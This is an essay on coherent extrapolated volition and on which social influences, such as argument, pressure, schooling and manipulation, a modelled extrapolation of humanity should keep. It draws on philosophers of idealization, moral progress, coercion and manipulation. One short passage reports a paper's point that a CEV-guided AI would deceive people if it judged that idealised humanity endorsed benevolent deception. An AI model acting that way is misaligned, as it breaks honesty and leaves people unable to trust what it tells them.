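# Legitimate Moral Growth, Manipulation and Coercion in a Joint Extrapolation of Humanity

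## Joint extrapolation and why it needs a rule about social influence

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for what a very advanced artificial intelligence should aim at. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published it in 2004 through the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought better and had developed further, and it would act where those wishes agree. It would do this instead of simply obeying people's present requests or following a fixed list of moral rules from its programmers.

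One of the improvements is that the people in the model have "grown up farther together". People who grow up together change one another by argument, but also by example, schooling, ridicule and persistence. Whoever builds the model has to decide which of those changes to keep.

Extrapolation means working out what people would want after specified changes to their knowledge, thinking and experience. In a joint extrapolation, the modelled people also influence one another. Influence is anything a person or group does, on purpose or not, that changes someone else's values. A filter is a rule for choosing which influences the model includes. An influence is legitimate if a joint extrapolation should keep its effects on people's values.

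### The clauses of CEV

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, describes Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B. The correction is easy because knowing where the diamond is would barely change Fred. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the same kind of correction to everyone alive and to much harder questions, where becoming better informed might take Fred years of learning and make him seem a stranger to his present self.

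The formula for CEV has eight clauses. Four of them alter the modelled people:

- "Knew more" corrects mistakes of fact, such as Fred's about the box.
- "Thought faster" also covers thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, prefer a simple one.
- "Were more the people we wished we were" applies the changes people would make in themselves. Fred decides to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others. In fact he hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.
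- "Had grown up farther together" lets the modelled people go on living in one another's company.

The other four clauses deal with the results. The AI should act where the extrapolation converges and leave options open where it does not. It should also act where wishes "cohere rather than interfere", which depends on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people hold them. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might offset a weak, confused one held by 60%. The last two clauses, "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" and the matching clause about interpretation, let people's extrapolated wishes determine the procedure itself. Yudkowsky therefore calls CEV an initial dynamic, a first procedure for finding out which procedure people would prefer.

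### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky grades an extrapolated wish by three quantities, which he admits are ad hoc. Spread is how unpredictable the wish is. If you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can know or compute today, your wish has spread. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you wouldn't want the banana if you were given it but would complain if you were refused it. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to your present self. At short distance, you would readily agree once you heard the explanation. At medium distance, you would need long education and argument before you agreed, and at long distance, you would find the wish incomprehensible.

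All three reduce the weight the AI should give a wish, and they reduce it faster for "do this" than for "don't do that". When the uncertainty is too large, the AI must stop rather than guess. In a late addition to the essay, Yudkowsky made the detailed weighting rules optional but kept the quantities.

Spread, muddle and distance matter for social influence because people are harder to predict when they interact, but these measures can't distinguish good influence from bad. If one broadcaster reaches every modelled household and repeats a flattering falsehood until everyone believes it, the outcome is predictable, so spread is low. The resulting wishes are consistent, so muddle is low as well. Distance is also short, because the falsehood flatters what people already thought and they would accept it today. An honest disagreement over a hard moral question could easily score worse on all three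 measures.

### "Had grown up farther together"

Yudkowsky spends only a few sentences on the social clause. He says the model should not extrapolate the person you would become by making your decisions "alone in a padded cell", because people predictably deal with other people and a model without company would be less realistic. The model should also include the "memetic and social forces contributing to niceness", where "memetic" refers to ideas and habits that spread from mind to mind. He adds that some of these dynamics may be "not worth extrapolating", such as a search for the most appealing trash-talk television show. He grants that nobody can predict social life exactly, but replies that individual minds are no easier to predict, so he asks only for predictable features and a calculation of the spread.

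Yudkowsky asks for two things here. The first is a prediction of what people would become, and a good prediction includes every influence on them. If people would watch the trash-talk show and grow coarser from it, the model has to show this. The second is a selection among those influences that keeps what makes people nicer and drops at least some of the rest. The two requests conflict whenever an influence is both strong and bad, and Yudkowsky gives no rule for that case. "Niceness" cannot serve as the rule without an account of which changes make people nicer, which is one of the things the modelled people will disagree about.

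Elsewhere in the essay, Yudkowsky writes that CEV extrapolates moral argument, emotion and shared memes, "everything that changes our choices", which seems to rule out any filter on social influence. Later he includes memetic forces only if we want them included, but what we want depends on the forces the model has already included. Yudkowsky recognises the same problem with wisdom. You cannot define it by asking what definition you would choose if you were wiser, because the question already uses the word, so you have to start with your present self and proceed in steps. But the first step in a joint extrapolation already needs some rule about social influence, and the present self has not supplied one.

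The omission is partly deliberate. Yudkowsky considers and rejects a model that extrapolates compassion but leaves out hatred, because the judgement that compassion is better came from a human being and so belongs among the things to extrapolate. He says that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. A handwritten list of good and bad influences would presumably be no more reliable.

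This is a serious reason for humility, but the programmer still has to make the choice. Yudkowsky also requires that the initial dynamic be well defined in an engineering sense, and he concedes that different satisfactory starting definitions might settle into different final ones. Admitting every social influence and admitting none are two possible starting definitions.

Yudkowsky would probably reject consent as a simple filter for deciding which influences to allow. Writing about the future world rather than the model, he says that he once wanted to rule out even the smallest nonconsensual touch. He later grew unsure, because doing so would remove a good deal of human nature, and not only the bad part. Children grow up under many influences they never agreed to, including their mother tongue and their parents' example.

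### The later restatement

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on an online reference site for mathematics and AI alignment, includes additions by Yudkowsky from 2023. It reduces the changes to three: people would know everything the AI knew; they would think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments; and they would know themselves perfectly and have better self-control. It omits growing up together and gives no reason for the omission.

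The restatement, though, distinguishes prediction from selection more clearly than the original does: "Every improvement is a change, but not every change is an improvement." The AI needs a description of valid directions of change. A prediction of what civilisation will think in a thousand years is not enough, because the AI would affect the answer, and because people might by then have wrecked their minds while trying to modify them. Arbital lists learning facts, considering more arguments and understanding oneself, but introduces them with "such as", so the list may be open. Yudkowsky had sorted moral mistakes in much the same way in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, where the obvious errors come from false beliefs about the world and from valid arguments that a person has not yet heard.

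One of the examples does involve another person. Somebody who wants revenge on the Capulets might drop the wish after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. But the other person in that talk only delivers an argument, which a book might also have delivered.

The closest thing to a rule for influence is in a companion page on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this literature appeared. The page counts time to consider more arguments as an improvement only if the arguments are not "hacking my brain". A rotating spiral pattern on a screen, for example, might change someone's mind without giving them a reason. The page uses conditions that we would endorse to separate valid arguments from those that merely change our minds. This outlines a filter for arguments, but the page does not judge influence through example, schooling, friendship or pressure.

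Arbital uses the word "filter" once, for a rule that applies if the contributors to the project reject the first result. A second extrapolation then discards the parts of people's decision-making that would act without care for others if they had unchecked power. This rule would not change a gentle, conscientious person whom a demagogue has misled.

### Between the padded cell and propaganda

Suppose the filter admits only facts and arguments. The modelled people can then learn any fact and test any argument, but they never live beside a stranger or watch a friend behave well under strain. Their situation is close to the padded cell, except that they are better informed. Yudkowsky brought other people into the model for the sake of forces that this filter would exclude, unless they all work by argument, which he never claims.

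Without a rule to filter social influence, the model includes the effects of propaganda and bullying along with everything else. Whoever has the largest audience has the most influence over what humanity "would want", and a campaign that changes people's views by wearing them down counts as moral growth.

An argument-only filter has a further weakness, because social pressure has already shaped the people who enter the model. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) reports that when researchers ask people to state their values in free text, the answers are full of slogans such as "Family Values", which may express a considered position or may only show which side someone is on. The paper attributes these slogans to intense social pressure on how people put their values into words. Excluding social influence from the extrapolation would preserve any effects of earlier pressure and remove the contact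 with other people that might have undone them.

*Coherent extrapolated dreaming*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, asks more generally what kind of environment is enough for wisdom to grow, and argues that CEV lacks a theory of what is capable of becoming wise. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) objects more broadly. It rejects the search for humanity's single hidden goal as not very useful, and observes that groups with different "thick" moralities (detailed codes tied to a culture) can live together without agreeing. This is a reason not to expect one answer from the model, but the problem of influence remains, because even neighbours who only coexist change one another's codes over time, and someone must still decide which of those changes to respect.

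### Two reasons to leave an influence out

Someone may object to an influence because it wrongs the person influenced, or because it leaves that person with values that are a worse guide to what is worth wanting. A lie told to a friend usually does both, which makes the two objections easy to confuse.

Whether an influence wrongs someone is a separate question from whether it makes her values worse. Suppose someone drags a woman to a slaughterhouse against her will and makes her look. He wrongs her, but what she sees is real, and her view afterwards may rest on better information. If a neighbour instead passes on a false belief about how animals feel pain, in good faith and without pressure, he wrongs nobody, but her values are worse as a result.

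The first complaint may not apply inside a model, because if the simulated woman is only a calculation, nobody is dragged anywhere. The second complaint still applies fully, because real people will live with what the AI concludes from her. Yudkowsky takes seriously the possibility that a simulation could be a person. He suggests requiring that the simulations not be sentient, but worries that this might bias the extrapolation or block it on some questions. If the modelled people could suffer, both complaints would apply to them as they do to us.

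So an account of why manipulation wrongs people does not settle what a joint extrapolation should do with the effects of manipulation. Rules for the AI's own conduct do not settle this either. *Position* (2026) points out that a CEV agent would deceive people if it concluded that idealised humanity endorsed some benevolent deception. The paper would hold AI to a minimum standard of honesty and lawfulness whatever extrapolated humanity wanted. Such a standard protects real people from the AI, but it does not settle whether one modelled neighbour's white lie may shape another's values.

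It helps to describe an influence before judging it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), for example, describes persuasion, manipulation, deception, coercion and exploitation in non-moral terms before discussing when each is permissible.

### A town of one hundred

One example is a modelled town of 100 people who are split 60 to 40 on whether farming animals for food is wrong. Yudkowsky gives a similar example, keeping chimpanzees in cages, which he lists with sending children to school among the ordinary practices that later generations might regard as crimes.

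People in the town change their views by six routes, each of which can lead from either view to the other. The majority view changes between runs so that neither view always has more supporters.

| Route | Towards "farming animals is wrong" | Towards "farming animals is acceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| An argument | A resident argues that the animals' suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating them | A resident argues that well-kept animals have good lives they would otherwise never have had |
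| A stay with others | A month with a household that keeps no livestock and eats no meat | A month with a herding family whose customs depend on its animals |
| Majority pressure | Neighbours stop inviting people who eat meat | Neighbours mock people who refuse meat at shared meals |
| An admired speaker | A much-loved doctor declares that she has given up meat, and gives no reasons | The same doctor declares that raising animals is decent work, and gives no reasons |
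| Schooling | Teachers present animal farming to young children as cruelty | Teachers present it to them as honest care |
| An all-night meeting | The defenders of farming give in at four in the morning | The opponents of farming give in at four in the morning |

These routes can also change the result without converting anyone. Arbital suggests that a small group strongly opposed to harming animals could be decisive under CEV, since most people would gain little from the harm. But the original weighting counts muddled opposition for less. An all-night meeting could therefore change the result by leaving thirty opponents too tired and confused to hold their view firmly.

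Comparing the two directions is a check on bias. Anyone who keeps the doctor's effect in one column and discards it in the other is probably judging the influence by the conclusion it leads to. The check works only if the paired cases match in every other respect. If the herding family shows its guest how the animals really live, and the other household shows its guest a staged film of a farm, it would be consistent to judge the two stays differently.

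## What makes a change of moral view an improvement

A woman in the town comes to think that farming animals is wrong, and a neighbour says that her views have improved. He could mean three things. On the result standard, the change is an improvement because her new view is closer to the truth than her old one. On the process standard, it is an improvement because of how she changed her mind, for instance by learning something about animals. On the endorsement standard, it is an improvement because the right person, usually the woman herself, approves of it before, during or after the change, or throughout.

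Most people judge past moral changes by their results, so they call the end of slavery progress because slavery was wrong. A joint extrapolation cannot treat open questions this way, because anyone who already knew whether farming animals is wrong would not need to model how a town's moral views would change to find out. A programmer who only felt sure of the answer, and used it as the standard, would be judging everyone's growth by his own opinions.

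The process standard lets the programmer start without knowing which moral views are right, but it needs an account of why a process gives authority to the views it produces. Tossing a coin and keeping people in a room until four in the morning are also processes, and neither seems to give a view authority. One defence is that the chosen process tends to lead to true views, but then someone has to be able to tell that it does. Another is that a view is right simply because this process led to it, but that leaves open why a coin toss would not do as well.

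People can endorse a change in their moral views whether or not it was an improvement. A sect that teaches its recruits to prize obedience will have grateful recruits, because it also teaches them to be grateful for what they learned. The woman in the town may be glad that she changed her mind, but she might have been just as glad if her view had changed in the opposite direction.

### Enoch's watch

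David Enoch turned the difficulty about process into an argument in *Why Idealize?* (2005). He was writing about theories on which something is good for you because you would want it under better conditions than your present ones, for example if you knew more. Philosophers call this replacement of actual wants by improved ones idealization. The theories are usually subjectivist, which means that your wants do more than point to what is good for you: they make it good. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, defends such theories and sets out Enoch's case in detail. It goes roughly like this:

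1. A theory that replaces your actual wants with the wants you would have in other conditions owes a reason for the replacement.
2. The natural reason is accuracy. You put a new battery in your watch because the watch will then be a better guide to the time.
3. Accuracy is a reason only if there is an independent fact to be accurate about. If the reading on your watch made it noon, a watch with a dying battery would still be right, and you would have no reason of this kind to change the battery.
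4. Subjectivists hold that there is no independent fact about what is good for you. Your wants settle it.
5. So subjectivists cannot appeal to accuracy.
6. The other reasons on offer fail too, so the idealization is ad hoc.

The sixth step needs the most argument. A subjectivist might say that improved wants give more believable answers than actual ones. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that one could invent any number of theories to fit the same answers, so a theory needs something else in its favour. Another defence is that people already trust their informed wants more. For example, someone unsure about a new job tries to imagine it vividly before deciding. Enoch thinks people do this because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that there is something to get right. He leaves subjectivists one option, which is to admit that ordinary thinking about value is confused and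 offer idealized wants as the best replacement for it. Enoch's concession is a large one because, as Sobel points out, many leading subjectivists presented their theories in this spirit.

One can support CEV without being a subjectivist. Someone who thinks there is a moral truth, which people approach by learning and thinking, can use the watch example in CEV's favour, but then has to show that each clause makes people better guides to that truth. Someone who thinks there is nothing to get right beyond humanity's extrapolated wishes has to answer Enoch with some other reason for each clause. "Knew more" is the easiest clause to defend, and it is much less obvious how to defend "had grown up farther together".

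### Sobel's reply

Sobel answers by comparing idealization to a careful test of which ice cream you like best. You would clean your palate between flavours, taste each one when equally hungry and vary the order. None of these precautions requires anybody to know your favourite in advance. They are meant to give you an accurate idea of what each flavour is like to eat, which is not a fact about value. Idealization likewise gives you an accurate idea of what an option would be like as part of your life. If your desire for something depends on a false picture of it, then in a sense you don't want that thing.

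He also rejects Enoch's claim that subjectivists should start from actual wants. Enoch thought that your good has to connect with you as you are, not with some improved stranger. But people seldom feel estranged from the wants they would have if they knew more. For example, a visitor who asks the locals where to eat, and then wants to try their favourite restaurant, does not find that want alien.

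On this view, a filter that admitted only facts and arguments would be too narrow, because Sobel counts what an experience feels like as part of the information. A month with the herding family would give the guest this kind of information, but only about what herding is like for herders. The town is divided over what it is like for the animals and how much that matters. Sobel also limits his reply to a person's own well-being, so it does not automatically apply to a moral dispute. In earlier work, he doubted that anyone could have an accurate impression of every option. For example, someone who has kissed many people can no longer experience a first kiss as a person who has never kissed anyone would.

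Enoch was not persuaded. In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, he returns to the complaint that philosophers who explain value in terms of our responses rarely let all of our actual responses count. In 2005 he had already asked why a theory should count only intrinsic wants, or only wants a person identifies with. One can ask the same about Sobel's accurate wants. Sobel's answer, that they are more truly wants for their objects, is convincing when Fred wants a diamond and points to the wrong box. It is less convincing when an experience gives someone a new concern, because then there was no earlier want to make more accurate.

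The philosopher Dorsey thinks critics and defenders of idealization both overlook that it can play very different roles in a theory. CEV uses it to correct people's beliefs, to remove desires they disown, and to let them gain new desires from the company of others. A good reason for the first is not automatically a reason for the other two.

### Explaining the old mistake

Charles Taylor and Alasdair MacIntyre compare moral views in pairs, so they don't need a final answer. In *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1993), Taylor describes practical reasoning as reasoning about transitions from one view to another. A transition is an improvement if it removes a contradiction or a confusion, or takes in something the old view ignored, even if nobody has proved that the new view is right absolutely. In Taylor's example, Joe resents Anne and vaguely assumes that nobody can both love and resent the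 same person, so he is unsure whether he loves her. Once he sees that people can do both, he understands that his earlier doubt was a confusion.

MacIntyre applies a similar idea to whole traditions of thought in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988). A tradition can run into problems that it cannot solve by its own standards. A successor is better if it solves those problems, explains why the older tradition could not, and keeps some continuity with what the older tradition's members believed. Those members can then understand the failure by standards they already hold.

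In the town, a farmer believes that taking a calf from its mother does no harm, because cows soon forget. A neighbour shows him a cow that has been calling for days. He already thought distress mattered, so he can explain his mistake in his old terms. A critic of farming who believes that all livestock live in misery might likewise realise, during her month with the herding family, that she had generalised from the worst farms. Both changes count as improvements on this account, though they go in opposite directions. This is good evidence that the account isn't built to favour either side, but it could leave the town with two better-informed camps and no way to choose between them.

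The doctor's announcement does worse, because a convert who has only her word for it cannot say what was mistaken in his old view. The man who gave in at four in the morning can explain his change by his tiredness, but at nine the previous evening he would hardly have recognised tiredness as a way to correct an error.

Much depends on whether the explanation is true. Propaganda often includes an explanation of the listener's mistake, such as "you only thought that because the meat trade lied to you." People may readily accept this, particularly because it excuses them. The account hardly applies to small children who learn at school that farming is cruel, because they have no earlier view to explain. It also compares the two views but leaves out what moved the person from one to the other. The farmer, for example, may have gone to look at the cow only because his neighbours shamed him into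 it.

### How some moral changes came about

Historically, moral progress does not seem to have come almost entirely from argument, so a programmer who excluded shame and other influences besides argument from the extrapolation might lose some of that progress.

Kwame Anthony Appiah, in *The Honor Code* (2010), studies practices that lasted a very long time despite arguments against them, then ended quickly. British critics had long called duelling unchristian, illegal and irrational, since the better shot could be in the wrong. Gentlemen knew this but fought anyway, because they would lose their standing if they refused a challenge. In 1829 the prime minister, the Duke of Wellington, fought the Earl of Winchilsea in a quarrel over Catholic emancipation, and drew much ridicule. Within a few decades duelling had almost disappeared from Britain. Appiah argues that it stopped marking a man as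 a gentleman once men in trade took it up, and that a duellist now risked looking foolish.

The case against foot-binding in China was also old, and earlier imperial bans had failed. Late in the nineteenth century, reformers such as the scholar Kang Youwei began to argue that the custom made the country a laughing stock abroad. Reformers founded societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. A family that gave up the custom could therefore still expect to find its daughter a husband. The practice collapsed in much of China in about a generation.

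In Appiah's account, the arguments enabled people to say what was wrong with duelling, but honour and shame did much to end it. His cases are partly about conduct, however, and a man who stops duelling for fear of ridicule may have the same values as before. Likewise, a mother who hated foot-binding but bound her daughter's feet only so that the girl could marry already wanted the custom to end.

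Abolition involved a deeper change of belief. Elizabeth Anderson (2013), in *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, notes that a nearly worldwide consensus on a right against enslavement emerged in the nineteenth century. She asks how we can know that this was learning without assuming that our own beliefs are correct. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), she answers that we can examine the process. If people changed their norms by learning or discovery, we have a reason to believe the outcome is progress. She names two such processes: reducing bias, and "experiments in living", in which people try out a way of life and see how it goes. Enoch's watch example doesn't count against her view here, because she treats a good process as evidence of a better norm and need not claim that the process makes the norm better.

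Many white abolitionists argued from general principles such as the Golden Rule. Slaveholders accepted the Golden Rule too, but said that in the slave's place they would wish for a kind master. Contention, meaning open struggle over claims through petitions, boycotts, strikes and revolts as well as words, made the question of slavery harder to evade. The Examining Ethics podcast episode *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018) describes Anderson's conclusion that the inquiry into slavery took many years, many kinds of people, and action as well as talk.

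Emancipation left open what free labour would mean. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) examines how freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States contested the terms on which they were to work. She finds that in each case they got more freedom than they would have had under the terms many white abolitionists derived a priori, and that their part in the struggle corrected some of the racist beliefs about them. Nobody tried the abolitionists' terms, so that comparison is less certain than the history itself. But it is plausible that people are more likely to overcome their biases when everyone affected can help to set up the experiments and interpret them. The method is harder to apply to the town's cattle, because they cannot do this.

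Moody-Adams's *Making Space for Justice* likewise treats progressive movements as sources of both moral inquiry and political change. A strike pressures an employer, but he also learns from it what his workers will not put up with, so it would be hard to classify with a filter that sorts influences into arguments and pressure.

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell put more weight on circumstances. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) they concentrate on inclusivity, or widening the circle of those who count morally, which they regard as one important kind of progress among several. They argue that evolution left people's hostility to outsiders flexible rather than fixed. People's loyalties tend to narrow when they see signs of threat, such as disease, raids or competition for food, and can widen when life is secure. Demagogues exploit this flexibility by inventing threats. People can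 also examine their norms and revise them by reasoning, which is easier when they are secure.

The "knew more" condition would correct for an invented threat. But it would not settle how safe the programmer should make the town, and on this theory the residents' moral views could depend heavily on that choice. The wider sympathies of secure people would justify choosing security only if one already counted wider sympathies as better.

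### What a filter limited to argument would do

If the argument-only filter were applied to Britain in 1800, the modelled gentlemen would hear every objection to duelling, most of which they already knew. But nobody would laugh at them, and no linen draper would embarrass them by fighting a duel of his own. Going by Appiah's history, they might well keep duelling. A supporter of the filter could answer that modelled people also think better than real ones, so an argument that failed in London clubs might persuade them. History cannot rule this out, because these arguments have only been tried on real people.

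The filter does better on foot-binding than one might expect, since it could record the mother's wish to be rid of the custom even if no one had made a pledge about marriage. It does worst on free labour. If Anderson is right, the freed people's demands helped to form the idea of freedom, so the modelled abolitionists could not simply look that idea up as a missing fact.

Ethics professors writing for the Prindle Institute grant that people often use reasoning to defend what they already think, and that political argument can entrench both sides further. They still hold that moral reasoning drives progress, provided it comes from mutual trust and respect. But people usually come to trust one another through acquaintance and example, and this filter excludes both, so the programmer would have to specify the trust directly.

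Another defence of the filter is that good reasons can later support a conclusion first reached by a bad route. A spiteful tip may lead the police to the right man, and the court may then convict him on evidence that does not depend on the informant's spite. Snobbery may have helped to end duelling, but the case against duelling does not rest on snobbery. For the same reason, a debunking argument, which casts doubt on a belief by pointing to its origins, leaves open whether something else supports it. The model could therefore exclude the shame and still keep the conclusion.

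It could do so only if someone in the model thought of the conclusion, and without the original route perhaps nobody would. A more permissive design would let any influence suggest new views, then keep the views that good reasons support. The danger is that people are good at finding reasons for what they already believe, as families who bound their daughters' feet did.

The programmer could ask residents who changed their minds under mockery to give their reasons to others whom nobody had mocked. If those listeners found the reasons convincing, the view would have support that did not depend on the mockery. If they were unmoved, the mockery was probably the main reason the residents changed their minds. But this check would be too strict in Jamaica, where the freed people had learned what bondage was by living in it, and a listener without that experience might reject a good reason.

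## Manipulation and coercion

Few people would want a model of moral growth to keep a view that someone adopted at gunpoint or through a confidence trick. But a filter for coercion and manipulation is hard to write, because philosophers disagree about what counts as coercion outside the clearest cases and have at least eight accounts of manipulation.

### Coercion and its baselines

Coercion means getting someone to comply by force or by a threat that leaves no acceptable alternative. In *Coercion*, Kiener distinguishes physical coercion, such as locking someone in a cell, from volitional coercion, in which the victim still acts, as when someone hands over money to a robber who says "your money or your life."

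Most modern work on volitional coercion starts from a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. In the simplified version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, you coerce someone if you credibly tell him that you will bring about some consequence if he does a certain thing, the consequence makes doing it less attractive than not doing it, and he refrains partly for that reason. A shopkeeper who stops eating meat because his neighbours say they will boycott him otherwise is coerced in this sense. If they drift away without saying anything, they have made no threat, though he may feel the loss just as much.

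A threat proposes to make someone worse off, so identifying one requires a baseline for comparison. In Nozick's example, a man who beats his slave every morning says that he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because the man should not be beating the slave or owning him at all. Nozick calls these the statistical and moral baselines. He uses whichever one the recipient prefers, and since the slave would prefer not to be beaten, he counts the proposal as a threat.

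Alan Wertheimer builds morality further into the definition of coercion. On his "two-pronged" theory, as Kiener describes it, the proposal must be wrongful and the victim must be entitled to give in to it. For example, you may damage a car to save your arm, but you may not kill someone to save your flowers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer also thinks that different baselines suit different questions.

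A moral baseline creates a problem for whoever builds the model. Suppose a town council tells a farmer to give up his cattle or pay a heavy fine. On a moralised theory, the council is coercing him if he has a right to keep cattle, but not if keeping them is a serious wrong and the fine is as legitimate as a penalty for cruelty. The builder would have to know whether farming animals is wrong before deciding whether to keep the effects of the fine.

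Joel Feinberg avoids this by measuring pressure instead. He places ways of getting people to act on a spectrum of force, from physical compulsion through coercion and manipulation to simple requests. *Coercion, compulsion, force* (2026), a university handout on his work, defines the pressure as how bad the threatened outcome would be minus how bad complying would be, both by the victim's own values. If the shopkeeper rates the boycott nine out of ten and giving up meat three, the pressure is six. If he is about to retire and rates the boycott only two, it is too weak to move him. Even the threat of a pat on the back can coerce someone who is terrified of it. A builder could use this measure without any opinion on farming, but would still have to decide how much pressure is too much.

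A threat, like the ridicule that ended duels, may change what people do without changing what they value. John Stuart Mill thought that social intolerance "roots out no opinions, but induces men to disguise them". If that is true of the shopkeeper, there is no change of values to filter out. But Thomas Aquinas thought that people who obeyed the law out of fear could get used to acting well and become virtuous. In the same way, after ten years the shopkeeper may sincerely hold the view that he first adopted to save his business.

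### Five cases

Manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually find objectionable. Simply calling everything between persuasion and coercion manipulation, and excluding all of it, would bring back the argument-only filter. A useful definition has to divide the space between them. These five cases are a way to test one:

- **Nagging:** A teenager asks for a new phone every day until his parents buy one.
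- **Peer pressure:** A group of friends makes it plain that they will drop a boy who won't smoke.
- **A graphic warning:** A picture of a diseased lung upsets a smoker who already knows the risks.
- **Guilt over a real wrong:** A woman reminds her brother that he broke a promise to their mother. He feels guilty and makes amends.
- **The Golden Rule:** A friend asks a harsh employer to imagine working for someone like himself.

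In its 2026 revision, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that people commonly call nagging and peer pressure manipulation. They would hesitate to use that word for the warning, the deserved guilt or the Golden Rule.

### Bypassed reason and hidden influence

One suggestion is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. This best fits the popular legend of subliminal advertising, in which a message too brief to notice makes people buy a drink. But the parents in the first case do reason, since they weigh the price of a phone against another week of nagging. If "bypassing" covers any influence that isn't rational, the definition includes nagging and peer pressure, but also the lung picture, the brother's guilt, many appeals to the Golden Rule and even dressing smartly for a job interview.

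A broader version says that manipulation either bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues against it with the story of Jacques, who believes after long reflection that life would not be worth living without God. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, finds the best arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques is persuaded and kills himself. James has told no lies and has left Jacques's reasoning intact. Gorin concludes that it is possible to manipulate someone using only good arguments. One could reply that James persuades Jacques for a wicked purpose without manipulating him, and the case is less clearly manipulation than an ordinary swindle is.

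Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Another of Gorin's cases fits this definition. A doctor thinks treatment would be wasted on a ninety-year-old patient who insists on having it. He tells her, truthfully, that 10% of patients don't survive the treatment, rather than that 90% do, and she refuses it. She knows the figure but doesn't notice that the wording influenced her decision.

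However, nagging and peer pressure are hard to miss, so neither is manipulation on this definition. Radim Belohrad suggests instead that the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. That fits a false friend, but the teenager does not hide that he wants a phone.

### Trickery and pressure

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) treats manipulation as an attempt to lead someone astray. Noggle imagines belief, desire and emotion as levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and a person should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what the person thinks there is most reason to do, and emotions should fit the situation. A manipulator tries to move a lever away from its ideal setting. The model manipulator is Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*, who uses hints and a misplaced handkerchief to convince Othello that his wife is unfaithful, then works on his jealousy.

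Noggle's account handles appeals to emotion well. If you describe starving children vividly so that a listener gives their suffering the weight you think it deserves, you have not manipulated him. For the same reason, the lung picture, the deserved guilt and the Golden Rule are not manipulative if the speaker is sincere. Claudia Mills has a similar account, on which a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. Anne Barnhill adds that the target falls short of the ideals in ways that typically don't serve her own interests.

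Pressure is harder to explain as trickery. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* gives the example of Taylor, who hates drinking but joins in because he needs his cheap room in a fraternity house. Nobody has tried to give him a false belief or a misplaced emotion. Noggle can explain some cases of pressure as trickery. He says a man who sulks when it is his friend's turn to choose the restaurant is trying to make his own wishes seem more important than they are. A nagging teenager might be doing the same, but the people who expect Taylor to drink need not be.

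Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King illustrate pressure with a patient who doubts that he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. Refusing would be awkward, but he could do it, so this isn't coercion. Nagging and peer pressure work the same way. The guilty brother may be under pressure too, since doing nothing is uncomfortable for him, even though his guilt is deserved. But Iago manipulates Othello without pressuring him, and most philosophers who write about pressure treat it as only one form of manipulation.

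Joel Rudinow therefore combined the two ideas and held that manipulation works by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. This view covers more cases but doesn't explain why people use one word for two such different things.

### Reasons, mistakes and indifference

Later philosophers have tried to find what tricks and pressure have in common. Gorin proposes that manipulators deliberately influence people in ways that fail to track reasons. Massimo Renzo (2025) says that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she does the wrong thing, or does the right thing for the wrong reason. He thinks manipulators use their targets' reasoning rather than shut it off. Iago, for instance, relies on Othello to infer from a handkerchief that his wife is unfaithful.

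On Renzo's account, the woman who reminds her brother of his promise helps him respond to a reason he already had. Nagging is a less clear case. The parents have a reason to want a quiet house, and they act on it. Whether the teenager has interfered with their response to reasons depends on which reasons matter, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several candidates, including moral, prudential, objective and subjective reasons.

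In 2025 Noggle revised his account to say that manipulation works by getting someone to make a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty mental state, while pressure produces an akratic choice, meaning one that goes against the person's own judgement of what is best. A boy who thinks he shouldn't smoke, but does so because he can't bear his friends' contempt any longer, has made the second kind of mistake. Taylor probably hasn't, since he may have calmly judged that a cheap room is worth some unpleasant evenings.

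Michael Klenk argues that manipulators choose a method because it works, without caring whether it reveals reasons to the other person. In one example, a politician who cares nothing for the environment wins votes with good arguments for protecting it. The voters reason well and reach a sound conclusion, but Klenk still considers them manipulated. He also thinks a cafeteria manager manipulates pupils by putting salad where they are most likely to take it. On his account, a health agency would be manipulating smokers if it chose the lung picture only because it cut sales, but not if it chose the same picture to make the danger vivid.

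Shlomo Cohen doubts that any list of conditions can define manipulation. In a 2025 book, he argues that it is a cluster concept, held together by the metaphor of operating a person like a machine. An influence is closer to the central cases if, for example, it exploits a psychological weakness, lacks transparency or has effects the target doesn't want. None of these features is necessary, and the concept has no sharp boundary.

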